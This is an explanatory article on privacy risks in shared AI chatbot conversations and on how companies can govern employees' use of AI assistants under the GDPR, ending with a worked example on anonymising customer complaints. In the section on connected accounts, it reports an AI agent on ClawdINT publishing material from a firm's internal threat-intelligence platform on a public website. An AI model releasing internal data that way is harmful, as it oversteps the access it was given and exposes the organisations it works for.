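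The researchers found privacy risks in 8,131 conversations, or 8%. User identifiers made up 49% of the private data and locations 40%, followed by financial data (4%), health data (3%) and login data such as access tokens (3%). These figures are estimates, since the method was 77.5% accurate when checked against human experts' judgement. It also had no separate categories for religion, political opinion or sexual orientation, so it may have missed some very private conversations.

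The finding that 8% of chats contain risky private data applies only to chats that somebody shared and that then ended up in a search index and an archive. People may avoid sharing their most intimate conversations, which would make the figure too low for private chats. But they may also be more likely to share a CV or a contract than a request for a recipe, which would make it too high. Without a comparable sample of unshared chats, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

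In longer conversations, 60% of the private disclosures came in the last quarter. The researchers suggest that people may become less careful as a chat goes on. The woman with the blood test might start with three anonymous numbers and, twenty messages later, mention her employer and her clinic. Anyone about to share a chat should reread the end with particular care. Copying the useful answer into an email is safer still, because it doesn't create a web page.

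ChatGPT lists existing shared links under "Data controls", Gemini lists them under "Your Public Links", and Grok's website has a page where users can remove each one. It is worth removing the links before deleting the old chats, and then checking what the assistant has stored in its memory. Removing a link stops people from opening the original page, but it doesn't delete copies in web archives or in a researcher's collection.

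## How a company can govern employees' use of AI assistants

Chrobok advises companies on using AI safely, according to Money.pl's *"Złota era" dla oszustów. Ekspert ostrzega* (2026), an October interview in which he also warned that chatbots build up a picture of us. The published descriptions of his talks, courses and episodes contain no procedure for companies, so the steps below come instead from regulators, security bodies and business advisers.

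### Find out what staff already use

Employees often start using AI assistants before their employer has any rules. In June 2026, Konrad Komornicki, deputy head of Poland's data protection authority, UODO, said that 54% of employees who use AI tools may be using them for work without telling their employer. This is often called shadow AI. He added that an employer who doesn't know what data reach an AI service can't meet the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires companies to be able to show that they handle personal data properly (UODO, 2026).

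To find out which AI tools employees use, the company probably needs to both survey its staff and check its network records. Network records show which AI services people open on office computers but miss personal phones. An anonymous survey can cover phones if people trust that they won't be punished for their answers. Meeting tools are easy to overlook. *Managing Shadow AI's Hidden Data Breach Risk*, Wiewiórowski's blog post for the European Data Protection Supervisor, includes note-taking bots among the unauthorised tools, alongside chatbots and coding assistants. If the finished list contains only products that the IT department bought, it has probably missed the unauthorised ones.

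### Sort the data

ULC Legal's *ChatGPT at work* (2026) notes how quickly staff can paste company material into a public tool, whether it is a list of customers, an unfinished contract, the company's financial figures or a CV from someone applying for a job. The CV falls under the GDPR, while the financial figures may contain no personal data and still be confidential.

Staff have to remember the categories of material, so a company should keep them few. Three are enough for most companies. Public material can go into any tool, and internal material only into approved ones. Restricted material, such as customers' personal data, passwords and source code, can be used only in a specific tool or with someone's permission.

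Classifying documents by type is quicker than classifying them by content, but less reliable. Grant Thornton's guide to AI transcription of meetings, *Jak wdrozyc Agenta AI do transkrypcji spotkan zgodnie z RODO* (2026), warns that transcripts often contain customer data, business strategy or remarks about health and employees' performance. A company therefore can't put all "meeting notes" in a single category. If employees label nearly everything "internal", or have to ask about every ordinary file, the company needs to rewrite the categories.

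### Choose between a ban, a business account and a local model

Samsung has tried two of these. In spring 2023 its semiconductor division in Korea allowed staff to use ChatGPT. *Concerns turned into reality* (Jeong, 2023) reported that in less than 20 days, employees had entered the contents of programs for measuring equipment and for tracking chip yields and defects. Samsung banned such tools in May, and *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reported that it had warned staff they could lose their jobs over a leak. Three years later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced business accounts for all the company's employees in Korea and for its consumer-device staff worldwide. The announcement comes from the seller, so it is good evidence that Samsung changed its policy but not that the new accounts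 prevent leaks.

A ban takes effect immediately, costs little and is easy to explain. It makes most sense when it is temporary, or when it covers one category of data or a service whose terms the company can't accept. The usual objection is that a ban drives employees to tools the company can't see. Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team warns in *"Shadow AI" risk in companies and institutions* that blocking well-known services may increase uncontrolled use.

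The evidence for this objection is weaker than its popularity suggests. In April 2026 the software company PagerDuty surveyed 1,250 office workers outside IT in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US. *Shadow AI at work* (Deslandes, 2026) reports that two-thirds of them had used AI tools at work that they believed company policy did not allow. That is strong evidence that rules alone don't stop people. But the figure doesn't compare companies that ban AI with companies that provide it, so it can't show that bans cause unapproved use. A ban might well reduce the total data leaving a company while moving the rest to personal accounts, where nobody can monitor it.

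An approved business account gives staff a good enough AI assistant that they have little reason to use other ones. The company gets a contract, under which the provider usually doesn't train on its data by default, and can close an employee's account when they leave. The company's data still goes to an outside provider, and even a well-written contract doesn't stop an employee from uploading too much.

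If a company runs a model on its own machines, prompts can stay in-house, as they can with a private user's local model. *Przewodnik po cyberbezpieczeństwie i sztucznej inteligencji dla mediów i twórców cyfrowych* (Adamczyk, Bartuzi-Trokielewicz and colleagues, 2025), a guide by Poland's state research institute NASK for journalists, recommends a local or company-hosted model for personal and confidential data, and advises against putting such data into public chatbots if no such model is available. A company that hosts its own model has to install updates and protect the stored prompts itself. If the model is much worse than ChatGPT, employees may quietly go back to ChatGPT.

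Most companies will probably do best with a business account for everyday work, a ban on putting company data into personal accounts, and a local model only if they regularly handle material that must not leave the company's own systems. A company has chosen badly if staff rarely use the accounts it pays for and its network records show steady traffic to other AI services.

### Check the contract against the GDPR

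A company needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR for each use of personal data. It normally has one for handling complaints or paying salaries, but it must check that using an AI assistant fits the same purpose. Consent is rarely a good basis for using employees' own data, because they can't easily refuse their employer. Health data also need a justification under Article 9.

If a provider handles personal data on the company's behalf, Article 28 requires a processor agreement. The provider must follow the company's documented instructions, keep the data secure, get permission to use subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. Consumer accounts normally come without such an agreement, even with training turned off, which is the main legal reason to keep customers' data out of them. A provider that trains its models on prompts is also using the data in them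 for its own purposes, so the company needs a separate justification for sharing that data.

Adamczyk and colleagues warn that prompts often go to servers outside the EU. A Polish company must still follow the GDPR and needs a legal mechanism for the transfer. For an American provider, this can be certification under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. The company can instead use standard contractual clauses, which are model terms approved by the European Commission, but it must then assess whether the destination country's law would undermine them. Storing data in the EU helps, though access by support staff outside the EU can still count as a transfer.

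In practice, a company either accepts a provider's standard business terms or pays for a plan with stronger ones. The exact plan matters. For example, the 2025 court order to preserve ChatGPT conversations covered the Team plan but exempted Enterprise. A common mistake is to sign an agreement for one plan while employees log in to another.

### Limit connected accounts

An assistant with access to a company's internal files may also publish what it finds. Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes an incident on ClawdINT, a website where AI agents research current events and publish assessments. One agent apparently had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal threat-intelligence platform. It found relevant material there, credited the source correctly and published a well-structured assessment on the public website. The agent was doing its job, but nothing separated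 internal material from public material.

Companies should decide separately what an assistant can read and where it can send or publish anything. An assistant that drafts replies to customers may need to read one shared inbox but not the personnel folder, and a person can send the replies. Adamczyk and colleagues recommend giving employees access only to the data and systems their work requires, and the same rule suits an assistant. Grant Thornton applies the rule to meeting transcripts, which should be open only to people who need them for their work.

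Old permissions often cause problems when an AI assistant can search the company drive. If someone mistakenly shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company in 2019, nobody may have noticed, but the assistant can now produce it in answer to an innocent question about pay. The company can find such files before staff do by asking the assistant about salaries and dismissals from an ordinary employee's account.

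### Train staff

Rzeczpospolita's *Co dziesiąty pracownik wrzuca firmowe dane do AI. Eksperci biją na alarm* (2026) describes a report by the security companies ESET and Dagma on Polish businesses. Half of employees did not know the rules of digital protection, and one in ten pasted sensitive data into publicly available AI models. Both companies profit from worry about security, but if half of employees don't know the rules, teaching them the rules may be an inexpensive remedy.

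Short exercises with the kinds of files employees use are more likely to help than a general annual course. A recruiter can practise on an invented CV, and an accountant on an invented invoice. High attendance is weak evidence that training works. The training has failed if employees can't say which tool they may use for a customer's letter.

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required companies that develop or use AI systems to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy training. EU lawmakers took up the proposal in 2026, so companies should check the consolidated text for the current wording. Even under the softer version, companies would in practice still need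 to train staff to handle personal data, because the GDPR separately requires suitable organisational measures to protect it.

The original duty doesn't require a certificate or a particular course. The legal chapter of the NASK guide suggests that a journalist should at least read a tool's instructions and terms of use. The European Commission's stricter guidance on Article 4 says that telling staff to read the instructions may not be enough.

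### Monitor in proportion

In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only". Gottumukkala had obtained special permission to use ChatGPT while the Department of Homeland Security blocked it for most other staff. The uploads set off automated security warnings, and officials reviewed whether they had caused any harm. CISA said his use had been short-term and limited.

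The monitoring worked in this case, even against the head of the agency, but the exception was the weak point. A company that makes an exception for a director should restrict what the director can upload and end the permission on a fixed date.

In April 2025, Chrobok discussed whether employers may inspect their staff's network traffic. Poland's Labour Code generally allows employers to monitor work tools when necessary for specific purposes, but they must tell employees at least two weeks in advance and respect the secrecy of correspondence. An employer can read every prompt, but it is usually enough to record which AI services people use and how much they upload. Data loss prevention software can also warn when a file contains something like a PESEL number, without a manager reading the rest of it.

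Too much monitoring creates a new store of private information, since employees may ask an assistant about an illness or a conflict with their boss. The monitoring system needs adjusting if the security team ignores most alerts, or if traffic to AI services drops suddenly while work continues at the same speed, which may mean that employees have moved to their phones.

### Prepare for mistakes

The law firm Morrison Foerster (MoFo) cites an IBM report in which 20% of organisations had suffered a security incident involving shadow AI. IBM studied only organisations that had already had a data breach, so the figure doesn't measure the risk for companies in general. It still suggests that a company should decide in advance who will respond when an employee uploads the wrong file.

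In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority said that an employee who enters personal data into a chatbot against the employer's rules causes a data breach. It isn't a breach if the employer permits the use, though it may still be unlawful for other reasons. The trade publication RetailDetail is therefore too broad in reporting that entering any personal data into a chatbot counts as a data leak.

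Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The company can send details in stages, but it must explain the delay if it reports after 72 hours. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must still record what happened. If the risk is high, it must normally tell the people affected as well.

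In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches. A company should keep to the 72-hour deadline until it has confirmed that such a change is in force.

Promising leniency to employees who quickly report their own mistakes is safer than punishing every mistake, because an employee who fears dismissal may delete the chat and say nothing. If the company learns of its leaks only from customers or journalists, employees probably don't trust the promise.

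### An example: 500 customer complaints

Suppose an employee of an internet provider wants to summarize a spreadsheet of 500 customer complaints for a meeting. The spreadsheet contains names, contract numbers and the customers' own words, so it belongs in the restricted category. Some complaints may also include health data. A customer might write that she missed a call from her oncologist because the line was down.

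The employee makes a copy and changes it before opening any assistant:

| Field | Does the summary need it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email, phone number | No | Delete |
| Contract number | No, but staff may need to find the complaint again | Replace with a number from 1 to 500 and keep the matching list inside the company |
| Address | Only the area, if faults may be local | Keep the town or region |
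| Date | Only roughly | Keep the month |
| Product | Yes | Keep |
| Complaint text | Yes | Remove names, numbers and health details |

Customers sign their messages and quote their contract numbers in them, so deleting the columns isn't enough. Software can easily find contract numbers if they have a fixed format. Polish names are harder to find because their endings change, so Kowalski can appear as Kowalskiego or Kowalskiemu. The employee should therefore read a random sample of 50 cleaned complaints. If three still contain a name, about 30 of the 500 probably do, and the file needs another cleaning.

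The company can still match the complaint numbers to customers, so the cleaned file remains personal data for the company. The right tool is an approved business account with a processor agreement and no connection to the customer database. If health details appear too often to remove reliably, a local model is better. The employee can ask for the main themes with the complaint numbers under each, then check several against the original complaints. If every complaint has exactly one main theme, the theme totals should add up to 500.

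If the employee has already uploaded the original spreadsheet to a personal ChatGPT account, she should report it immediately and, before deleting anything, note the time, the file, the account and whether the model-training setting was on. Then she should remove any shared link and delete the chat and the uploaded file, which may also be stored in a separate file library. The company should also ask OpenAI to erase the data.

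If she reports the upload at 4 p.m. on Friday and the company can confirm it immediately, the 72 hours end at 4 p.m. on Monday, because weekends count. The data protection officer, or whoever handles privacy, must work out what someone could do with the information. If callers can get into a customer's account with only a name and a contract number, the company should change that check the same day. Quick deletion, no shared link and no sensitive details would support a decision not to report, but the company must record that decision and its reasons. The decision would be very hard to defend if the upload included PESEL numbers or health details, and the company might also have to write to the customers.
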